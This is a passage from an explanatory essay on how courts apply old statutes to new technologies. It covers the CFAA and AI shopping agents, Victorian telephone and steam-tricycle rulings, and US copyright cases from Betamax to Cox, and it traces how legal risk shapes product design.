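# How courts applying pre-AI statutes shape the design of AI agents

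## How an old statute comes to govern a new machine

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as browsing the web, buying things or making phone calls, with little human direction. The US Congress has passed no general law on such software. A judge who hears a dispute over an AI agent therefore usually turns to a pre-AI statute, meaning a law passed before modern AI, whose general wording may or may not cover the agent. The main American examples are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which forbids accessing a computer without authorization, the wiretap laws of the 1960s, and the telephone rules of 1991. Lawyers also use "agent" in an older sense, to mean a person who acts for another, and software is not an agent in that sense just because it is called one.

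In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, for instance, a federal appeals court had to decide in 2026 whether a shopping agent "accesses" a website under the 1986 act. Such rulings affect what engineers build and what investors fund. They may push designers towards products that do less harm, or towards products that suit established companies. To trace that influence through a case, it helps to know how judges interpret old statutory language, how far a typical lawsuit gets, and how a company weighs its risk while the case is pending.

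### How courts read general words

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2018), a guide for members of Congress, opens with an imaginary law: "No vehicles in the park." It is unclear whether the law covers bicycles, baby strollers or drones. Judges approach such questions in two main ways, which the guide's 2023 update calls textualism and purposivism. Textualists ask what the words meant to an ordinary reader, while purposivists ask what problem the legislature wanted to solve and read the words to help solve it.

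In practice, most judges use some of both. *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (Sidhu, 2025) explains that they often start with the text and may stop there if its meaning is clear. If the text is ambiguous, they look to the neighboring words, earlier decisions, the events that prompted the law, committee reports, and the practical results of each reading.

Two disputes over inventions show how differently courts can rule. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a man's conviction for transporting a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. A 1919 act punished anyone who knowingly moved a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and it defined the term to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails." An airplane arguably fits those words. Justice Holmes nevertheless threw out the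 conviction, because "vehicle" in everyday speech brings to mind something that moves on land, as everything the act listed did. He also refused to guess that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers the exclusive right to perform their music "publicly for profit," at a time when there were no commercial radio stations. Congress did not change the wording when broadcasting arrived, but courts soon held that a station performs a song by broadcasting it, even though each listener sits alone at home. In *Twentieth Century Music Corp. v. Aiken* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history with approval and stated the principle behind it, that courts should read the act by its basic purpose when technological change makes its literal terms ambiguous. The Court then used that purpose to limit the right, holding that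 George Aiken did not "perform" songs by playing the radio through four ceiling speakers in a Pittsburgh chicken restaurant. A contrary ruling would have made countless bars, beauty shops and dentists' offices infringers and let composers collect many times over for a single broadcast.

Neither statute mentioned the machine in question, so silence alone cannot explain the results. Airplanes were well known in 1919, yet Congress left them out of a detailed list. Radio was still new in 1909, so its omission meant little. AI agents are closer to the radio case, but courts will not necessarily find them covered. Some judges will apply a statute's plain words whatever the result. In the employment case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) held that the limits of the drafters' imagination are no reason to ignore what a law requires.

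*McBoyle* also differed from the radio cases because the government wanted to imprison a man. Holmes insisted that a criminal law give "fair warning" in language that ordinary people understand. Under a related principle, the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Sidhu recounts that in 1820 Chief Justice John Marshall already described the strict reading of penal laws as an old practice. In 2008, four justices relied on lenity to read the "proceeds" of a crime in a money-laundering statute as profits, not gross receipts.

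Lenity matters to technology companies because the CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets private parties sue. Its words must mean the same thing in both kinds of case, so a company defending a civil suit can argue that a broad reading would make ordinary users criminals. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), that argument influenced the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. A company can't make the same argument about a statute that carries only civil liability.

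The justices disagree about how much lenity influences their decisions. In a 2024 bribery case, the majority gave six reasons for reading the statute narrowly, and lenity was not among them. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that lenity lay behind the decision, "whatever the label."

A harder question, on which judges disagree, is how much weight to give consequences that appear only after a law has passed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched an official database for a purpose that department policy forbade. The Supreme Court held that a person "exceeds authorized access" under the CFAA by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they may lawfully see. The majority relied mainly on text and structure, but added that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount" of ordinary activity, such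 as reading personal email on a work computer. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that how people use computers in 2021 is no evidence of what Congress found plausible in 1984, when it passed the first version of the law. A judge who accepts that objection will give little weight to the popularity of AI agents when reading a statute from the 1980s.

### How far a lawsuit gets

A federal civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which names the law at issue and the remedy the plaintiff wants. The Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2026) describes the usual steps from there. The defendant answers, or asks the judge to dismiss the case because the complaint fails as a matter of law. If the case continues, the two sides exchange evidence, a stage called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because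 the undisputed facts settle the matter. Whatever remains goes to trial, and the loser can appeal.

Courts take a long time to settle how an old statute applies to a new machine. In the year to June 2026, the median civil case that reached trial took 33.7 months to get there, and the median appeal took a little over ten months more. The Supreme Court receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and accepts 50 to 80.

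Few federal civil cases go to trial. Judges encourage the parties to settle, as the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains, to spare them the expense and delay of trial. Of the 407,379 civil cases that ended in federal district courts in fiscal 2025, 1,681 reached trial, or 0.4%, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%, and there were more than five times as many trials. These figures somewhat overstate how much goes undecided, since judges decide many legal questions on motions without a trial. But a settlement can leave the law as uncertain as it was when the case was filed.

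Plaintiffs who cannot wait three years ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the defendant's conduct while the case is pending. The judge weighs who is likely to win and which side would suffer more harm in the meantime. The losing side can appeal at once, so new questions often first reach an appeals court this way. The appeals court is then predicting the outcome from limited evidence. The case returns to the trial judge, where it may well settle. The Congressional Research Service notes that temporary orders can sometimes effectively resolve a case. A young company with one product may not be able to stay in business while an order blocks that product.

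Even a ruling that binds later courts may not decide who wins the case. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a dispute over automated copying of public web pages, hiQ won an important appeal on the CFAA but later accepted a judgment against it for breach of contract, as Ropes & Gray notes.

### Why design changes before any judgment

A software company cannot leave a product unchanged for three or four years while a court decides a case. Some statutes also provide for statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that the defendant owes even if the plaintiff proves no loss. Under those statutes, each month the product runs unchanged adds to the damages the company might owe. So companies act on their lawyers' estimate of what a court would do, and revise their plans when that estimate changes.

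A simple model captures the choice. The company picks the option with the lowest value of

C + p × D

where C is the cost of precaution (engineering, fees and any profit the company gives up), p is the probability that a court will hold it liable, and D is the damages it would then owe.

The figures in this example are invented. A company plans an AI agent that places orders on other companies' websites, and expects a profit of $10 million before legal costs. A statute sets damages at $500 per violation. The company expects 40,000 orders, so it will owe $20 million if a court counts each one as a violation. The last two columns show the same options after a court grants a preliminary injunction on the same legal theory in a suit against another company.

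| Option | Cost of precaution | Chance of liability | Total expected cost | Chance after the injunction | Total after the injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch as planned | $0 | 30% | $6.0m | 60% | $12.0m |
| Redesign so that users confirm each order | $2.5m | 10% | $4.5m | 30% | $8.5m |
| Buy a license from the websites | $5.0m | 1% | $5.2m | 1% | $5.2m |
| Drop the product | $10.0m in lost profit | 0% | $10.0m | 0% | $10.0m |

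The redesign is the cheapest option until the injunction makes the license cheaper, even though no court has ruled on this company's product and the product is no more dangerous than before. Before the injunction, the websites could charge at most $4.3 million for a license, because the company would redesign rather than pay more. Afterwards they can charge up to $8.3 million. If they refuse to license at all, the company redesigns the product, or abandons it if the redesign's chance of liability is above 37.5%.

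Lawyers start recommending such adjustments soon after early rulings. After the appeals court's decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which did not end the case, the law firm Ropes & Gray told AI developers that "architecture matters" and that they should consider carefully how they build their products.

### Too much care and too little

The table gives each option a fixed chance of liability. Real companies can usually take slightly more or less care, without knowing where a court will draw the line. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, commented on the same ruling that a software provider will count as the responsible actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line." He predicts inconsistent outcomes and high defense costs in his comments, which appear alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

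The classic analysis of how such a line affects behavior comes from Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their working paper of the previous year, Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, sets out the mathematics. Let x measure how risky the company's conduct is. B(x) is the benefit to the company and L(x) the expected harm to everyone else. The best level for society, x*, is the point at which a little more risk adds exactly as much harm as benefit. The court will set a legal limit, but the company learns it only afterwards. F(x) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below x, and so the probability of liability. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its expected gain is

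B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and at x* a small increase in risk changes that gain at the rate

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where the primes mark rates of change. The first term is positive. It reflects the chance that the company escapes liability and never pays for the extra harm, which is a reason to take too little care. The second term is negative. Extra risk raises the chance of paying for all the harm, including the part that lawful conduct would have caused anyway, and that is a reason to take too much care. Which term is larger depends on the case.

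Suppose, again with invented figures, that at x* the harm is $10 million and the chance of liability is 50%, so the company expects to pay $5 million. Taking one step less care would save the company $1 million and raise the harm to $11 million. If that step also raises the chance of liability to 52%, the expected payment rises by $0.72 million, which is less than the saving, so the company takes less care. If it raises the chance to 60%, the expected payment rises by $1.6 million, so the company will not reduce its care and may even take more than society would want.

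The working paper shows that companies may take too much care even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. If courts charge only for the harm above the lawful level, the second term disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care. The paper also shows that multiplying penalties by one over the chance of punishment, the familiar way to make up for violators who escape, is right only in special cases.

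Calfee and Craswell also consider a fixed fine, K, the nearest thing in their model to statutory damages. The company's expected gain becomes B(x) − K × F(x), which does not depend on the harm. The fine produces the right amount of care only if K equals L′(x*)/F′(x*), the extra harm from a little more risk divided by the extra chance of liability. A legislature that set the fine decades before the technology existed could match that value only by luck. Under such a fine, a company has a legal reason to lower its chance of liability, but none to make changes that lower only the harm.

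### Start-ups and large firms

The model assumes a company that cares only about average outcomes and can pay whatever it owes. Large firms fit that description better than start-ups do. In American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers, win or lose, and the bill depends more on the complexity of the case than on the size of the defendant. A $3 million defense, also a hypothetical figure, would take 30% of the profit that the company in the table hoped for, while a firm with a billion dollars in profit would hardly notice it. The large firm may also have a dozen products that would benefit from a favorable precedent, which can justify fighting a case that would not be worth its cost for one product alone.

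Limited money can also make a start-up bolder. Suppose one has the same product but only $4 million to lose. Launching as planned carries a 30% chance of ruin, an average loss of $1.2 million. Redesigning costs $2.5 million for certain and still puts the rest at risk. On these numbers the start-up launches the riskier version, because most of the $20 million in damages would go unpaid. An injunction, by contrast, stops the product however little money the defendant has, and investors who fear one may not fund the launch.

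Unclear law can also hurt large firms. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that uncertainty hurts companies when regulators pursue the worst offenders first. They say this helps explain why big, well-advised corporations lobby for clear rules and accept less favorable ones to get them. A clear rule with a high fixed cost can suit an established firm well.

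### Two ways to judge a design

A design is safer if it lowers the chance or size of harm to users or third parties. Designers typically do this with confirmation steps, containment (limits on what the software can reach), logs, and limits on the data it collects. The best evidence that a ruling made a product safer is a fall in measured harm, such as fraud losses, injuries or mistaken purchases per thousand uses, compared with similar products that the ruling did not affect. The presence of a safety feature is weaker evidence, since users may click through a confirmation box without reading it.

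An incumbent-friendly design gives an established firm a veto, a fee or a cost advantage over newcomers. The evidence for this comes from license terms and refusals, compliance costs as a share of revenue at small and large companies, and whether new firms still enter the market and find investors. Whether the lawsuit caused the change also matters for either label. A design that appeared before the complaint, or spread equally in countries with different laws, probably has another explanation.

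Designing around a law means changing a product so that the law's wording no longer covers it, whether or not the harm changes. A company can do this without making anyone safer or protecting any rival.

A single design can both protect a website and help it exclude competitors. Suppose an AI agent has to identify itself to every website through its user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser or bot. A site can then trace a fraudulent order to the agent that placed it and block a faulty agent. A site that sells its own shopping agent can also use the string to block a competitor's.

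## The telephone and the steam tricycle in Victorian Britain

Within a year of each other, two English courts ruled that an old word covered a new machine. One held that a telephone was a telegraph, and the other that a steam-powered tricycle was a locomotive. Both cases are old enough that historians can compare what followed with events in other countries.

### A telephone becomes a telegraph

The British state bought the country's telegraph companies under acts of 1868 and 1869. It gave the Post Office, a government department, the sole right to transmit telegrams. An act of 1863 had defined a telegraph as wires used for telegraphic communication and the apparatus connected to them. *The Telegraph Act, 1869* widened the term to cover any device that sent "messages or other communications by means of electric signals."

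The Post Office soon had a large investment to protect. The government expected the purchase to cost £2.5 million, but by 1891 the cost had reached nearly £11 million (Kay, 2014, *Inventing telephone usage*). In 1879 two private companies, one holding Alexander Graham Bell's patent and the other Thomas Edison's, opened telephone exchanges in London, where operators connected one subscriber's line to another's. The Post Office took both companies to court.

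The two companies merged in May 1880, seven months before the judgment. Kay (2015), in *Troublesome telephony*, attributes the merger partly to pressure from the lawsuit and partly to the fact that neither company had both a good transmitter and a good receiver. The new United Telephone Company controlled both patents.

In court, the company argued that the acts could not apply to a process unknown when Parliament passed them. The telegraphs of 1869 sent clicks down a wire by breaking and restoring a current, while the telephone carried a human voice. Leading scientists supported the company. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had written a very general definition of "telegraph" for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but he swore in *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880* that he had not meant even this definition to include the telephone. Another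 physicist, John Tyndall, swore in *Legal Testimony, John Tyndall, January 28th, 1880* that scientists had not contemplated such an instrument before Bell and Edison.

The court ruled for the Post Office in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880). Mr Justice Stephen agreed that Parliament had not been thinking of telephones, but found that it had chosen "language embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity." He also relied on the purpose of the 1863 act, which let telegraph companies open streets, put up posts and hang wires over highways. He reasoned that it would be absurd for those powers to depend on how the electricity conveyed the information.

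Stephen also rejected the idea that a telephone is only a long speaking trumpet. The Spectator's *The Exchequer Division of the Supreme Court decided on Monday*, a news item from the week of the judgment, summarizes his reasoning. If the wire carried the sound itself, the listener would hear it after a delay that grew with distance. Sound takes nearly five seconds to travel a mile through air, but a telephone call has no such delay. The instrument must therefore use electricity to reproduce the sound at the far end. Stephen added that the statute's words would cover even wireless electrical signaling, if that were possible.

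His argument from purpose supports giving telephone companies the same powers over streets as telegraph companies, since both need posts and wires for the same reasons, but it does not show that Parliament had a reason to reserve telephones for the state. Stephen could extend the monopoly because the 1869 act had adopted the earlier definition and broadened it. Purple Motes' *classifying communications services* (2011) calls the judgment reasonable and well argued, but objects to the result. Parliament could not have based a telephone monopoly on the features of a device it had never seen. On this view, courts should not apply restrictions to unknown means of communication unless the law explicitly accounts for established freedoms such as freedom of the press. The Post Office would then have had to ask Parliament for a telephone monopoly.

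### What the licenses did to telephone growth

After the ruling, neither the telephone companies nor the Post Office could run a telephone business alone. The companies owned the patents and the Post Office owned the right to transmit messages, as BT's *private and municipal telephone companies* points out. They compromised on a system of licenses, which the 1869 act left to the discretion of the Postmaster General, the minister in charge of the Post Office.

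Under the terms Kay describes, a company paid the Post Office 10% of its gross receipts, or £2 of a typical £20 annual subscription. It could serve subscribers only within a few miles of a town's center, and it could not open public call offices for people without a subscription. The Post Office would build the trunk lines between towns and rent them to the companies. It could also open competing exchanges, and it kept the right to buy the companies at set intervals, starting in 1890.

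The historian Charles Perry argued in 1977 that government policy had delayed the telephone in Britain. Comparisons with the United States seem to support him. At the end of 1887 the United States had 158,732 telephones and Britain had 26,219. The United States had more than three times as many per person.

Kay rejects the comparison because the British had better alternatives. London had twelve postal deliveries a day in 1879. The price of a telegram fell from a shilling to sixpence in 1885, and within two years the number sent annually rose from about 33 million to over 50 million. The youngest telegraph boys earned seven shillings a week, or about £18 a year, so a business could employ a messenger for less than the price of a telephone. Some towns did not want an exchange. Promoters sought subscribers in Gloucester in 1880, 1883, 1885 and 1886, but did not find enough until 1887. Britain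 also had more exchange subscribers than any other European country from 1883 to 1886, according to figures in a Sheffield newspaper that were not adjusted for population.

The patent monopoly also mattered, and it probably cost subscribers more than the Post Office's 10% royalty did. United and its affiliates charged £15 to £20 a year in most towns, but the price outside London fell to £10 as the Bell and Edison patents neared expiry in 1890 and 1891 and competitors announced their plans. That cut was much larger than the royalty. Companies also struggled to get landowners' permission to run wires over their property.

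The ruling also did not cover every telephone. The 1869 act exempted lines between premises with the same owner, an exception the House of Lords described in *Postmaster General v National Telephone Co Ltd* (1909). Milne (2007) found in *British business and the telephone, 1878–1911* that businesses first used telephones mainly to improve communication inside the firm. The Scottish shipbuilder William Denny needed no license for its private system, which by 1883 had 22 wires connecting its yards, forges, foundries and private houses.

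Still, some of Kay's evidence suggests that the limit on each company's territory held back the public exchanges. Many firms wanted to call a mill or warehouse in the next town, not a neighbor. Birkenhead's exchange opened in 1882 but did not cover its costs until 1885, when it gained a connection to Liverpool across the Mersey. The network grew quickly after the Post Office dropped the limit in November 1884 and allowed companies to build their own trunk lines. Patents cannot explain that growth, because they did not expire until years later, and cheaper telegrams should have slowed it.

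A court victory for the company might not have kept the state out. *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (Wallsten 2005) compared European countries and found that government control over telephones depended mainly on the state's involvement in the telegraph. A British government that lost in court would have had the same motive to seek a new law. The paper also found that countries with state monopolies had substantially fewer telephones than those with private monopolies, after adjusting for income. Licenses that let the state take over a company's assets were associated with fewer telephones and higher prices. These are correlations, but the British licenses contained a similar right. The ruling probably mattered most because it gave the Post Office immediate control, on terms it could set itself, without a debate in Parliament.

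The Post Office gained a fee, a veto over newcomers and some protection for its telegraph revenue. The established telephone companies also did well. By 1894 the National Telephone Company, originally an affiliate of the United Telephone Company, had absorbed all the others. The Post Office's own exchanges had only 4,691 lines in March 1892.

The ruling did not make telephones safer. The main license terms dealt with money, territory and who could use the service, not with accidents from overhead wires or the privacy of calls. Slower growth may even have made people less safe, since police and fire brigades were among the first subscribers in most areas and telephones let people report fires quickly.

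### A tricycle becomes a locomotive

The Locomotive Acts were more clearly connected to safety. From 1861 Parliament regulated the steam engines that hauled heavy loads on public roads, where they could frighten horses, damage the surface and start fires. The 1861 act's full title refers to tolls on the "waggons and carriages drawn or propelled by" locomotives.

The 1865 act, often called the Red Flag Act, required at least three people to operate a locomotive. One had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help control horses. The speed limits were four miles an hour on highways and two in towns and villages, as reproduced in vLex's report of *Cooper v Hawkins*. An amendment in 1878 shortened the distance to 20 yards and dropped the general requirement for a flag, but someone still had to walk in front. The amendment also defined a locomotive as one that moved by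 steam or any other non-animal power.

In 1881 Sir Thomas Parkyns rode a light tricycle that could run on pedals, steam or both. Magistrates convicted him of breaking the Locomotive Acts. He appealed, but in *Parkyns v Priest* (1881) the Queen's Bench Division upheld the conviction, holding that the tricycle was a locomotive.

The duties in the acts suited a heavy engine with a crew, not a tricycle, and few people at the time would have called a tricycle a locomotive. Fifty years later, in *McBoyle*, Justice Holmes relied on ordinary speech to hold that a criminal statute did not cover an airplane. The English court was also reviewing a criminal conviction, but it followed the broad definition.

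Parliament had less excuse for overlooking light steam vehicles than for overlooking telephones. Around 1860 Thomas Rickett, who managed a foundry in Buckingham, built steam carriages with a reported top speed of 19 miles an hour for the Marquess of Stafford and the Earl of Caithness. Parliament could have exempted such vehicles in 1861, 1865 or 1878, but it did not.

### Did the ruling stop the motor vehicle?

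Parkyns and the Greenwich engineering firm A. H. Bateman had planned to manufacture the tricycle for sale, but it did not go into production after the conviction. Customers could lawfully run it on steam only at walking pace and with two helpers, which removed most of the reason to buy one.

Changing the engine did not help, because the definition covered every power source except animals. Edward Butler built a petrol tricycle in 1888, but two years later he wrote that he had stopped developing it because the authorities would not allow it on the roads. In October 1895 John Henry Knight drove a petrol carriage through Farnham, in Surrey, and was soon in court for having neither a license nor a person walking ahead.

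Technical limits and weak demand also held back light vehicles, especially those powered by steam. Rickett's first carriages, built before the acts existed, needed a boilerman at the back as well as a driver, and he found only a handful of buyers. In France, which had no equivalent rule about walking escorts, De Dion, Bouton and Trépardoux made steam vehicles in the 1880s but sold few. De Dion and Bouton turned to petrol after seeing Daimler's engines. *Parkyns v Priest* therefore probably prevented a small British trade in steam tricycles rather than an early car industry. The broad definition did more damage once petrol engines made light vehicles practical, as Butler's experience suggests.

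Lack of capital is harder to separate from the effect of the law, because investors had little reason to finance a vehicle that its owner could not legally drive at a useful speed.

The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 removed the obstacle by creating a class of "light locomotives," weighing less than three tons unladen. These no longer needed a crew of three or an escort on foot, but they had to carry lights at night and a bell or similar warning device. The act set a maximum speed of 14 miles an hour, which regulators immediately reduced to 12. It took effect on November 14, 1896, fifteen years after the tricycle case.

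Promoters founded the Daimler Motor Company in Britain in January 1896, before the new act passed but when reform was already likely. That timing supports the view that the old rules had discouraged investment. But petrol engines had also improved greatly since 1881, so the new act alone does not explain the industry that followed.

Applying the rules to the tricycle probably did not make the roads safer. A person on an ordinary pedal tricycle could ride faster than four miles an hour without an escort. Steam added the dangers of a burner and a boiler, but an escort could not prevent an explosion. Keeping the machine off the road avoided any accidents it might have caused, but too few light steam vehicles ran in Britain to provide a useful accident record for comparison.

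The courts could also deal with dangerous engines more directly. In 1880 they held the owner of a traction engine liable after its sparks set fire to a haystack, even though its operators had taken all reasonable care. That rule gave owners a reason to prevent fires, whatever the size of the engine. The escort rule, by contrast, imposed the same duty on a light tricycle as on an engine weighing several tons.

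Makers of pedal cycles and horse-drawn carriages had no part in the case, but they gained from the absence of a competitor. The government was exempt from the rules. In 1903, magistrates at Aldershot heard a charge that a steam locomotive belonging to the Crown had exceeded two miles an hour. According to vLex's report of the appeal, the court held that the speed limit did not apply to the locomotive because Parliament had not expressly mentioned the Crown.

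## Copyright law and the design of recorders, file sharing and streaming

American copyright law gave engineers more room to design around it than the Locomotive Acts, which Victorian engineers could not escape by fitting a different engine. When a machine copies a song or a film, a judge has to decide whether the customer or the company did the copying. From the 1980s onwards, those decisions often depended on technical details, such as where a company kept an index or how many copies it stored, and engineers began to choose those details with lawsuits in mind.

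The Copyright Act of 1976 gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it and to perform it in public. It does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Judges developed the rules for such liability, and *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces the two main ones. For half a century, appeals courts held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew of an infringement and encouraged it or materially contributed to it. They held a company vicariously liable if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement, even without knowing about it.

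### The videocassette recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, the first videocassette recorder for home use. They argued that viewers infringed copyright by taping broadcasts and that Sony was liable for supplying the recorders. The trial judge ruled for Sony and the appeals court for the studios. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Ochoa recounts that the justices had first voted five to four for the studios, until Justice O'Connor changed her mind. Americans owned about 800,000 recorders at the time of the trial, and manufacturers had sold about 10 million by the time the justices heard the case.

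The majority borrowed a rule from patent law. A company that sells an ordinary article of commerce is not liable when some buyers use it to infringe a patent, as long as the article also has lawful uses. The Court held that selling copying equipment is likewise not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

The Betamax had two such uses. Some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, the host of a children's program, gave evidence that they did not mind if viewers taped their programs to watch later. The Court also held that, even when the owner objected, this kind of taping was usually fair use, an exception that excuses some unlicensed copying.

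The test was easy to pass. Justice Breyer later calculated that only about 9% of recordings were of programs whose owners had agreed to taping. The word "capable" also let judges consider uses that had not yet developed. The opinion did not mention video rental, which became a large industry and earned a great deal of money for the studios that had tried to stop the recorder.

Sony did not have to change the Betamax, and other manufacturers could build recorders without asking a studio's permission. According to a Jotwell review, entrepreneurs and venture capitalists relied heavily on this protection when they developed later copying technologies. But Sony had no further contact with a machine after selling it, so it could not tell which owners were building illegal libraries of films or stop them. The ruling did not settle what the law expected of a company that stays connected to its customers,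 and so knows more about how they use its product and can do more to stop illegal copying.

### From Napster's index to Grokster's network

Napster started in 1999. Its software stayed connected to Napster's own servers and sent them the names of the music files on each user's computer, which the servers listed in a central index. When a user searched the index and clicked on a song, the software copied the file directly from another user's computer, so Napster's servers never held the music.

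Record companies sued Napster, and in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that they would probably win on both contributory and vicarious infringement. Napster would be a contributory infringer if it learned of specific infringing files and failed to act. It also had the control that vicarious liability requires, because it could search its own index and bar users who shared infringing files.

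Napster then added filters, but the trial judge was not satisfied with how well they worked and in July 2001 ordered the company to keep file transfers switched off. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order the next year, and the free service never returned.

Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed software that worked without the central index. The Supreme Court described both systems in *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005).

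| | Napster | Grokster | StreamCast's Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the songs were | Users' computers | Users' computers | Users' computers |
| Where the index was | Napster's servers | "Supernodes," users' computers with spare capacity | In some versions, nowhere; each computer searched its own files |
| How a search traveled | To Napster | To a supernode, which could ask other supernodes | From one user's computer to the next |
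| What the company saw | File names and searches | Neither searches nor transfers | Neither searches nor transfers |

Decentralization had an engineering purpose. A network without a central server costs its operator less and keeps working when one machine fails, which is why universities, libraries and government agencies also used peer-to-peer systems. But decentralization made searching less efficient. If each computer on a network like Morpheus has four neighbors and passes a request along for seven steps, as many as 4,372 computers may handle a search that Napster's index could have answered at once. Supernodes reduce this traffic, but a company interested only in fast searches would probably have kept a central index.

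### Why makers gave up control

Contributory liability required knowledge of the infringement and a contribution to it, while vicarious liability required control over the infringement and a financial benefit from it. Neither depended on how much infringement a product caused. A software company could hardly avoid contributing its own software, and it needed revenue, but its engineers could design the product so that the company lacked knowledge and control.

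The Ninth Circuit accepted this defense in 2004. It read the Sony ruling to mean that the maker of a product with substantial lawful uses was liable only if it knew of specific infringements while it was contributing to them and failed to act. Grokster and StreamCast contributed by distributing the software, and they could not see what users did with it afterwards. Film and music companies had notified them of 8 million copyrighted files on the networks, but the notices did not make the two firms liable because they had no central server through which to act on them. The court also found no vicarious liability, since the firms could not supervise their users and had no separate duty to police them.

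On this reading, a maker that tried to reduce infringement could end up worse off than one that did not. Suppose that users of a program share 10,000 copyrighted songs, and its maker adds a filter that blocks 9,000 of them. If a court decided that the filter gave the maker control and held the maker liable for the remaining 1,000 songs, the maker would owe at least $750,000, at the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work. A maker with neither an index nor a filter would owe nothing, although its users could share all 10,000 songs.

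In a paper from February 2001, the month of the Ninth Circuit's Napster ruling, the lawyer von Lohmann advised developers that basic architecture decisions might affect which legal defenses they could use. *Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law* (von Lohmann, 2003), a primer he wrote as an attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, ended with twelve specific strategies for developers.

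Some of the advice made software less safe. A question-and-answer page for developers, which Tech Insider reproduces, warned that automatic updates might increase a developer's legal risk. It suggested notifying users of a new version and letting them choose whether to install it. But automatic updates also let a software company fix a security flaw on every machine, including those of users who ignore notices.

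StreamCast still had some control over who used its network. It could block internet addresses, and it blocked those of organizations that it believed were trying to monitor infringement there.

Infringement continued on a large scale. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the two programs and were sharing billions of files a month. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on Grokster's network were copyrighted, a figure the defendants disputed. In September 2003, five months after the trial judge ruled for the two companies, record labels began suing individual users.

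### What the inducement rule changed

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit in 2005. It held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting that infringement and shows the aim by clear statements or other active steps. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough, and neither is giving them ordinary technical support.

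The evidence against StreamCast was unusually direct. An executive had written that the company would be ready to capture Napster's 32 million users if a court shut Napster down. A proposed advertisement included a question about where users had gone "when the lights went off at Napster." The chief technology officer hoped to get sued because a lawsuit would bring publicity. Both companies also sold advertising, so they earned more as use of their software grew, and most of that use was infringing.

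The Court added that neither company had tried to develop a filter. The Ninth Circuit had considered this irrelevant, but the justices treated it as further evidence of intent. In a footnote, they said that the lack of a filter would not by itself prove liability.

The new rule weakened the protection companies had gained by giving up control, but it did not forbid decentralized networks. A company with the same software, more careful emails and no advertisements aimed at Napster's users might have won. The rule therefore gave companies a stronger reason to change their marketing than their code. It also gave them conflicting incentives about filters, because having no filter could count as evidence of bad intent, while a working filter could help prove the control needed for vicarious liability.

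The Court did not decide whether Grokster passed the test from the Sony case, and the justices disagreed about it. Justice Ginsburg, writing for three of them, found too little evidence of lawful use. Justice Breyer, also writing for three, noted that about 10% of the files on Grokster's network appeared to be lawful, similar to the 9% of recordings in the Sony case. He wanted to keep the Sony test because its clarity let inventors know in advance that a product with real lawful uses would not expose them to huge damages. Six months after the decision, von Lohmann (2006) told developers in version 5.0 of his guide that the ruling had addressed some of the issues they might face, but by no means all.

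Grokster shut down in November 2005. File sharing continued through BitTorrent, another peer-to-peer system, and copyright owners turned to internet providers. In 2013 and 2014 record labels sent one provider, Cox, more than 163,000 notices alleging infringement by its subscribers. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion in statutory damages, or nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

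The Supreme Court overturned the finding of liability in March 2026. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Court held that Cox had neither induced infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. Seven justices said that these are the only two ways to prove contributory infringement. A provider can now examine what its users do without becoming a contributory infringer because of what it learns, but it also has little reason to act on that information. Justice Sotomayor objected that internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability, whether or not they act against infringement.

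Control can still create liability, because the ruling did not address vicarious infringement. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely more on that theory. He also expects companies that host users' files to keep removing infringing material when notified, since a 1998 statute protects hosts that do so from damages. The statute does not require them to look for infringement themselves.

### What innovators told Carrier

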